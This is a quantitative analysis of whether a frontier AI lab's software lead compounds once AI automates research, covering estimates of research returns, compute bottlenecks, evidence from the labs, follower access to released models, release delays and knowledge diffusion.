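Image recognition is a closer match to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought considers these less relevant to leading AI systems. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

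The table shows what different values would mean for two labs three months apart, assuming that AI does all the research, lambda is 1, and the leader's software level initially doubles every six months. The leader's software level starts at 1.4 to 1.5 times the follower's.

| r | Where the value comes from | p | Leader's level divided by follower's after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Forethought's low end for fixed chips | −1 | 1.2 |
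| 0.8 | Chess; low end for image recognition | −0.25 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | Median for image recognition | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Forethought's high end for fixed chips | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | High end for image recognition | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| 4 | Forethought's high end before the correction for fixed chips | 0.75 | past the explosion date |

The uncertainty about image recognition alone therefore covers a lead that shrinks and a lead that more than doubles within a year.

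Eth and Davidson adjust the historical estimates of r both up and down. They adjust upward partly because better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning and faster ways to run a model, which might as much as double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency gains might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

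They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast. More chips let researchers run more experiments, and each increase in scale made new discoveries easy. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have neither advantage. But better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The size of the cut is a judgment, and the cut moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it.

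### A correction for scarce chips

A rough formula can replace that judgment. Research needs labor and also computing power for experiments, and AI researchers add only to the labor. Suppose that

research effort = compute^k × labor^(1 − k),

which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. In a competitive market, k equals compute's share of research spending. At leading labs that share is probably between 59 and 75 percent, so k is about two thirds. If chips are fixed, a thousandfold increase in labor then raises research effort only tenfold. The returns parameter falls from r to (1 − k) × r, a third of its former value, and progress accelerates only if the original r is above 3.

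OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 gives an estimate of r for language models. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software progress cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. The research input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. Dividing by three corrects this to 0.32. The same correction lowers the image recognition estimate from 1.4 to 0.47, and the ratio between the two labs in the table would then fall from 1.45 to 1.27 in a year.

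The OpenAI figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also drew on. Academic research grew more slowly than the labs did, so including it would lower the input's growth rate and raise r. The calculation also assumes that software progress was steady.

The rate of software progress used in the calculation may also be too low. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the OpenAI calculation gives an r of 2, or 0.67 after the correction for fixed chips. At fiftyfold, the corrected value is 1.1. Some of the underlying growth estimates assume that all labs have equally good software at any date, which can't be right if one lab has a software lead. Correcting for differences between labs could lower at least one of these estimates by up to a factor of nine.

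### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is 1. This elasticity describes how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. Careful thought can replace many experiments when σ is high, but when σ is low, researchers need more experiments to make use of more ideas.

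The table shows how much a lab's research effort increases if AI multiplies its research labor while its chips stay the same, with labor and chips given equal weight.

| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 330 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the lab runs. If two labs have the same chips, but AI has multiplied the leader's labor by 1,000 and the follower's by 500, the leader puts in 98 percent more research effort than the follower when σ is 2.58, 41 percent more when it is 1, and 0.1 percent more when it is 0.5. Better AI therefore gives the leader almost no advantage when σ is low.

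Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. It measures how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, allowing for fixed differences between companies.

The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, since a lab may need to test its ideas at close to that scale. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

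The two versions give different results because AI models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

If σ is above 1, a lead compounds in the long run when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Otherwise, research effort levels off at both labs, and the gap narrows because the leader faces harder problems.

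We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is particularly damaging for the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

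### Gains that depend on scale

Past estimates of r may also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an experimental study that Epoch AI discusses, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of neural network called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, roughly the study's estimate of frontier training compute in 2024 and 2025, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

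If much of past progress came about this way, a lab with fixed chips would progress more slowly than r implies, however good its AI researchers were. A lead in research tools would then matter less than the ability to pay for larger training runs. But the study's largest run used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the measured progress, and those gains may depend less on scale.

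The post concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible. It estimates about a 15 percent chance that software improves 100,000-fold in one year.

### Limits to parallel research

Even with unlimited chips, a lab might not be able to use a million AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if the lab can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, as in a long training run.

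The standard law of motion has no such limit. It allows for diminishing returns, but with enough researchers, progress can still be as fast as one likes. Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps a lab to divide and coordinate research, such as software for running teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of coordinating them. This leaves three possibilities once AI does the research:

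- Coordination improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. The usual condition on r still holds.
- Coordination improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole. Progress still accelerates, but less, so a lead compounds more slowly.
- Coordination improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

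In the last case, the gap widens while the growth rate is rising. Once growth settles at a faster pace, the gap stays constant, as it does on Ord's path.

Trammell's argument weakens only the estimates above 1. If r is below 1, progress on fixed chips still fizzles out. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast coordination improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell does not estimate this rate but suggests an experiment to find when adding AI agents stops helping. Larger and larger groups of agents would try to make training a small language model more efficient.

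Trammell thinks coordination has rarely been the main constraint. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment records without years of training. This constraint also doesn't apply if AI speeds up research by becoming more intelligent rather than more numerous.

### Feedback from chips and the wider economy

AI progress can also accelerate when r is below 1, if AI helps design chips or earns money that pays for more research. The 2025 version of the model by Davidson and colleagues used an r of 0.825 from the chess program Stockfish, about 1.3 from other software, and 5 for computer hardware. If AI did all software research with an r of 0.825, growth would slow. If AI also did 3.5 percent of hardware research, the total would reach the threshold of 1 (0.825 + 5 × 0.035 = 1).

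The latest version is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Separately, Forethought gives a probability of about 50 percent that software feedback alone can sustain acceleration, 65 percent for feedback through chip technology, and 80 percent for feedback through chip production.

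These wider loops don't necessarily help the leader. If both labs can buy the same new chips, the chips multiply both growth rates by the same factor, and the acceleration exponent, p, still determines whether the gap widens. With an r of 0.825, AI progress as a whole could explode while the leader's software advantage shrinks.

### Evidence from inside the labs

All of these estimates use data from before AI did much of the research. More recent evidence comes from the labs. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to assess the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The finding that progress had doubled compares the latest period with March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

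Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3.

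METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, which is the most relevant finding for the value of r. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

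Outsiders who look only at released models will also tend to underestimate the leader's speed. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's latest internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

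A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of researchers' own work, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

1. Capability comes from both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra puts this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
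2. Software progress needs both labor and experiments. If these are equally important and the function is Cobb-Douglas, progress rises with the square root of labor. AI must therefore multiply labor by 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep adding more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak confirmation. In an earlier review of a survey of Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

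The second step depends heavily on σ and on the weight of compute. If compute's weight is two thirds instead of one half, AI must multiply labor by 8 to 27. If the weights are equal but σ is 2.58, AI must multiply labor by only about 3 to 6. If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labor could more than double software progress, so the observed speedup would need another explanation.

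Cotra then finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution has to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find. The historical estimates of r leave this open, and one year of acceleration at one company is not enough to establish it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

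OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, compares agent use with the cost of human labor and tracks code, experiments and a capability index. It describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Invention may be one of AI's weaknesses. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval (October 2026), AI agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gain from a human innovation. If humans still supply most of the important ideas, AI may be doing too small a share of research for the leader's better software to widen its lead, even if r is above 1.

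### Why a speedup doesn't reveal r

Suppose a lab's growth rate doubles during a year in which its software level rises tenfold. It seems natural to conclude that r is above 1, since growth has sped up. But the law of motion has two parts, research effort and the difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate shows only their combined effect. With lambda equal to 1,

change in ln g = change in ln E − β × change in ln A.

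The doubling of growth and the tenfold rise in A are known, so the value of β depends on how much research effort, E, increased. The table gives three possibilities that fit the observed speedup.

| Increase in research effort | β | r | Gap between identical labs after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.30 | 3.3 | widens quickly |
| 10 times | 0.70 | 1.4 | widens |
| 30 times | 1.18 | 0.85 | narrows |

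The more effort it took to double the growth rate, the lower r must be. Research effort includes people, chips and AI, and nobody has a good measure of the total. The labor speedups inferred from METR's finding ranged from 3 to 27 times, depending on σ and the weight of compute. This uncertainty alone means r could be above or below 1.

Part of a speedup may also come from AI taking over more tasks, and that part ends once AI does all of them. A lab with an r of 0.7 would still speed up sharply while it was automating its research, then slow down. To observe r directly, researchers would need to check whether each doubling of the software level came faster than the last at a lab where the stock of chips and AI's share of the work stayed constant. Labs are now increasing both.

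## A follower with the leader's tools or less compute

The calculations so far assumed that both labs had the same number of chips and that the follower did its research with its own models. But labs sell access to their models, including to rivals, which helps a follower. Some labs also have far more chips than others, which holds back a follower that has fewer.

### Whitfill's fast-follower argument

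Parker Whitfill, co-author of the study that estimated how easily research labor can replace compute, doubts that self-improving AI would secure the leader's position. The argument uses future GPT models from OpenAI as an example and needs four premises:

1. OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8.
2. It then sells access to GPT-8.
3. Anyone with access to GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9, even if they never built a GPT-7 or GPT-8 of their own.
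4. OpenAI has no legal or technical way to stop competitors from doing this.

A fast follower could therefore take the lead with GPT-9 after spending far less on research than OpenAI.

Under the law of motion, the third premise is only partly right. GPT-8 would give the follower better AI researchers, but not the methods OpenAI used to make GPT-8. The follower would still have to find equally good methods before it could improve on them, although it could find them much faster than OpenAI did. Suppose OpenAI's software level rose 100-fold over the two generations, and the follower is still where OpenAI started. With lambda at 1.2 and beta at 1, so that r is 1.2, a follower with the same chips that uses GPT-8 throughout would achieve the same 100-fold rise in 13 percent of the time OpenAI took.

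OpenAI would keep improving in the meantime. If the follower always has OpenAI's newest model, both labs put in the same research effort. When beta is 1, equal effort adds the same amount to both software levels, so by the time OpenAI has gone from 100 to 1,000, the follower has gone from 1 to 901. The follower has nearly caught up, but it can't overtake OpenAI without an extra advantage, such as more chips, better luck or leaked methods. Whitfill's argument is therefore a better reason to think a lead might not compound than to expect the follower to win.

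The usual replies concern the second and fourth premises. The leader could keep its best model for internal use, forbid competitors from using it for AI research, or release it late.

### How much access stops a lead from compounding

The access share, s, is the share of the gap in research tools that the follower closes by using the leader's released models. At s = 0 the follower has only its own models, as Gan assumes for the rival in *Agreements Have a Clock*. At s = 1 it has the same tools as the leader. The access share changes the growth of the capability gap, x, as follows:

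1. Without access, the gap in tools equals the capability gap, x. With access, it falls to (1 − s) × x.
2. The leader's better tools raise the logarithm of its growth rate by λ(1 − s)x compared with the follower's. Harder ideas lower it by βx.
3. While the gap is small, the difference between the two growth rates is therefore about

 dx/dt = g × (λ(1 − s) − β) × x.

The gap grows at the rate g × (λ(1 − s) − β), so the lead compounds only if r(1 − s) is above 1. It stops compounding when the access share s reaches 1 − 1/r, which is about 17 percent if r is 1.2, 29 percent if r is 1.4, and 50 percent if r is 2.

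At one sixth, a follower whose software is half as good as the leader's needs tools only 12 percent better than its own.

Suppose again that lambda is 1.2, beta is 1, and software doubles every six months. If the follower has no access to the leader's tools, a small gap initially grows at 28 percent a year. If it has full access, the gap halves about every six months, because the labs have equally good tools and the follower's next ideas are easier to find than the leader's.

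If r is below 1, the lead doesn't compound even when the follower has no access to the leader's tools. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised AI research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if the increase is at least 15 percent, so their estimate is about three fifths of the threshold.

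### Restrictions on competitors

Leaders already try to limit what competitors do with their models. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes classifiers that enforce part of this ban by detecting work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to an older model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. For developers who connected to the model directly, such requests were refused by default. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards.

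These classifiers show that a leader can restrict competitors by technical means, but they may not lower s much. Suppose the released model closes the whole tool gap on the tasks the leader allows and none of it on the rest, and that each kind of task has a fixed weight in research (a Cobb-Douglas function again). The access share s is then the combined weight of the allowed tasks. If r is 1.2, the leader's lead compounds only if it blocks tasks that make up more than five sixths of the research, but Anthropic describes its classifiers as narrow. The restriction is more effective if other work can't make up for the blocked tasks, because those tasks then slow down the whole project.

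Price can also limit access. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, a competitor with 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would pay about $150 million a year, which a large company can afford. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, though it's unclear how much of this goes into AI research. The cost would matter more once AI did all the research, because a follower would then want to buy as many AI researchers as the leader runs itself. The leader might also refuse to sell that much computing time.

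Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a proposal to do the opposite of what Anthropic did. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. If the leader's research tools were then only as good as the follower's own models, and the follower used the leader's best model, the gap would close at the rate g × (λ + β). With r = 1.2, that is 2.2 times as fast as with fully shared tools. The law of motion doesn't support the proposal's other claim, that the frontier would stop advancing, because the leader would still make progress with older tools and a follower that overtook it would push the frontier further.

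The AI Futures Project includes a milder version among its options for slowing AI development. As Gan describes it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab would do its capability research with the model it had some months earlier (nine in the project's example). If that lab started selling each model three months after building it, its customers would have better research tools than its own researchers.

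### Release delays

Labs often use a model internally for months before they sell it. According to Acharya and Delaney in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to hold that model back for months. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, said that before its general release, the GPT-6 Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. He said it had raised productivity so much that some product plans moved forward by six months, which is only indirect evidence about research. Liberty also notes that Astra had barely come out when OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a significantly more capable successor.

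Leaders have commercial reasons to delay releases, but governments can cause delays too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staggered the release of its Sol model in June 2026 after the Trump administration asked it to over security concerns. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that controls on a known model leave a gap, because the company's staff can keep using better models that it hasn't disclosed. Such controls lower the follower's access share without slowing the leader.

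If both labs grow steadily at the same rate, a release delay of D months and a lag of L months give

s = 1 − D/L.

If a follower is six months behind the leader and gets the leader's models three months late, it closes half the tool gap. If the delay is as long as the lag, s is zero, because the follower's own model is already as good as the one the leader is selling.

The lag in this formula has to be measured from the leader's internal models. Open-weight models trail the best released closed models by about four months. If the leader holds its models back for three months before release and open developers release theirs immediately, the true lag is seven months and s is 4/7, or 57 percent. With a six-month delay, s is 40 percent. Both values are above the one sixth needed at r = 1.2 but below the 75 percent needed at r = 4.

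A fixed release delay sets the follower back more as progress speeds up, because the leader improves more during it. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower and the delay is three months. If software doubles once a year, the released model closes three quarters of the tool gap. If it doubles every six months, the released model closes half the gap, and if it doubles every three months, the released model doesn't close the gap at all.

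In the long run, the lag shrinks to the release delay of D months and stays there. A follower that is further behind than this has better tools than the leader had at the same stage, so it progresses faster than the leader did. Once it reaches the level of the newest released model, it has the same software and tools the leader had D months earlier. From then on, it progresses as the leader did, D months later.

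The table shows this for a six-month lag and a three-month delay. Lambda is 1.2, beta is 1, AI does all the research at both labs, and the leader's software initially doubles every six months. The last two columns give the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Time from start | Lag with access (months) | Access share | Ratio with access | Ratio without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
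| Start | 6.0 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 0.00 | 5.6 | 20 |

The gap narrows at first, then widens after about ten months, when the access share falls below one sixth. Access to released models therefore caps the lag in months, but if r is above 1 and the delay never shortens, access only postpones the widening of the capability gap. To keep s constant, the leader would have to release its models sooner and sooner as progress accelerated.

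The forum post *Model access for third-parties* makes a similar point about safety researchers outside the labs. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses figures from the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this lag would hinder those researchers.

| Date in the forecast | Research speedup from the newest model | From a model 3 months old | From a model 6 months old |
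|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

A three-month delay reduces the speedup by a factor of 1.4 in the first row and 20 in the last. According to the post, these figures probably overstate the loss for safety researchers, because AI speeds up their work less than it speeds up software research. This caveat doesn't apply to a rival lab, which does the same kind of research as the leader. But the figures come from a forecast of very fast acceleration, and the same delay would matter less if acceleration were slower.

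According to the post, it is also more likely than not that labs won't widely release AI researchers better than humans until they have superintelligence. In that case, s would be close to zero just when AI had taken over the research.

### A follower with fewer chips

Once AI does all the research, twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, just as software that is twice as efficient can. In the simplest case, compute and AI labor therefore enter the law of motion with the same exponent:

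g = constant × (compute × A)^λ × A^(−β).

Suppose the leader always has more compute than the follower by the same factor, and each lab uses its own models. The extra compute raises the leader's growth rate. If r is below 1, the leader's software lead lowers it on balance, because its ideas are harder to find. The two effects cancel out when

x = ln(compute ratio) × r / (1 − r).

The software gap settles at this value wherever it starts. With twice the compute, the leader's software ends up twice as good as the follower's if r is 0.5, and 16 times as good if r is 0.8. The leader can also run twice as many AI researchers at any given level of software, so its total AI workforce is 4 times as large as the follower's if r is 0.5, and 32 times as large if r is 0.8.

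The gap can take a long time to reach its long-run size. Suppose r is 0.8, lambda is 1, the labs start with equally good software, and the follower's software initially doubles every six months. If each lab's stock of chips is fixed, the leader's software is 2.5 times as good as the follower's after one year and only 7 times as good after five.

If r is above 1, the gap never levels off, and a leader with more compute keeps pulling away. But a follower with more compute can overcome a software lead. If the follower has twice the leader's compute and r is 1.4, the leader's software has to be more than 11 times as good for its lead to grow. Otherwise the follower gains on the leader and eventually overtakes it. At r = 2, the threshold falls to four times.

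Gan's law for the leader's progress can convert a compute disadvantage into a delay in months. In the earlier example, the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months. A follower that starts with the same capability but always has half the compute takes 22 months. When the leader finishes, the follower has covered 44 percent of the distance on the capability index.

### When experiments need compute

Setting the exponents equal assumes that chips help only by running AI researchers, but labs also need chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that limiting a rival's compute may therefore slow its software progress as well as its training runs.

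With the Cobb-Douglas function from the estimates of r, experiments have weight k and labor has weight 1 − k. The formula for the gap becomes

x = ln(compute ratio) × r / (1 − r(1 − k)),

where r is the value before any correction for fixed chips. The middle column of the table uses k = 2/3, the estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The last column uses k = 1, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where software progress depends on experimental compute alone. Each entry is the software ratio at which the gap settles if the leader has twice the compute.

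| r | k = 0 | k = 2/3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | no resting point | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | no resting point | 64 | 4 |

The need for experiments narrows the gap because it reduces how much the leader's better AI adds to its research. At k = 1, better research tools make no difference, and only the leader's extra chips keep it ahead.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that past advances at the frontier came mainly from larger training runs, with only modest contributions from shared or company-specific methods. It concludes that no developer is likely to stay ahead without rapidly growing compute. But humans did most of the research behind those models, so the finding is weak evidence of how much a lab could achieve with far more AI systems doing research.

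A follower with less compute may also gain less from the same methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the Transformer's efficiency gain was about four times as large in training runs with thirty times the compute. If two labs trained the same design at those two scales, the lab with more compute would have a software level about four times the other's, even if neither had any secret methods.

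*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models trained on small budgets will eventually approach the performance of the best models. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Both get the same improvements in algorithms and the same cheaper chips. The difference between their models' prediction errors grows at first, then shrinks, because each increase in compute reduces the error by less than the one before. But the ratio of their compute keeps growing, and a small difference in prediction error could still mean a large difference in research ability. The assumption that both have the same algorithms also rules out a software lead.

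Access to the leader's models can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If research depends only on AI labor (k = 0) and the access share stays constant, the gap settles at

x = ln(compute ratio) × r / (1 − r(1 − s)),

provided that r(1 − s) is below 1. Suppose r is 1.2 and the follower has half the leader's compute. With no access, the gap grows without limit. If the follower can close half the tool gap, the leader's software ends up 8 times as good, and with full access, 2.3 times as good.

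## Diffusion and leakage in two-developer models

A follower that pays for the leader's models gets better research tools, but it still has to find the leader's methods itself, except for those that reach it through publications, new employees, copied outputs and theft. Formal models with two developers usually combine all of these effects into one diffusion term, which speeds up the follower by an amount that depends on how far behind it is.

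### How knowledge reaches the follower

Publication is the simplest channel, though *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that labs increasingly keep insights about algorithms unpublished for commercial reasons.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence long and often moves between companies in a researcher's head. Contracts and trade secret law can protect specific information, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) they don't stop general methods and expertise from spreading. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable employers.

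In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Toner cites an Anthropic report of much larger efforts by three Chinese companies, which used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that three US security agencies jointly warned about the practice.

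It's unclear how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation probably isn't even the main factor, partly because it can replace only some stages of training.

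A thief can steal a lab's methods or a whole model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Stealing a model means taking its weights, the numbers that training produces. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023.

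### Gan's follower equation

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan represents all these channels with a single number, the diffusion rate δ:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research progresses by the same kind of law as the leader's, so it speeds up as the follower's models and compute improve. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some support for tying diffusion to the size of the gap. It finds that developers improve most in the categories where they trail their best rival, although this may be because they work harder on their weaknesses.

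Gan uses the equation to work out how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that halts. Suppose the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and the gap is G₀ when the leader stops.

1. The gap, G, shrinks at the speed a + δG. Own research closes a fixed amount each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of what is left.
2. After t months, the gap is therefore (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.
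3. This reaches zero when t equals the catch-up time,

 T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

 The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.
4. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its speed was a + δG₀, so the lag was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

 T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With no diffusion, u is zero and the catch-up time equals the lag. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer its catch-up time is relative to its lag, because less and less is left to copy.

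For example, a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months imply that u is 3.9 and that diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months after the halt and the rest in the next six. It would need about 30 months to close the whole gap with its own research alone.

More diffusion (a higher δ) always shortens the catch-up time if nothing else changes. But if two followers start with the same lag and speed, the one that gets more of its progress from diffusion has weaker research of its own and takes longer to catch up. Gan holds the lag at six months and varies the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion. The catch-up time is 12 months when that share is 81 percent, 7.6 months when it is 41 percent, and 6 months when it is zero.

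### What a slower leader risks

A leader might slow down instead of halting. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG, and it moves towards a resting value of

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If the leader's research is at least as fast as the follower's own research, excluding what the follower copies, the follower never overtakes. If the leader's research is slower, the follower eventually overtakes, provided both keep going. The diffusion rate affects how close the follower gets and how quickly, but not whether it overtakes.

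A leader that stays above the threshold can still lose most of its safety margin. If its speed is below a + δG₀, the gap shrinks, and so does the catch-up time.

### What the calibration implies

Gan calibrates the full model, in which both sides accelerate, by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This gives a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent of the gap per month. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 0.13 times the leader's pace. Since research speed in this model rises with the square root of compute, the leader could match the follower's pace with 1.7 percent of its own compute.

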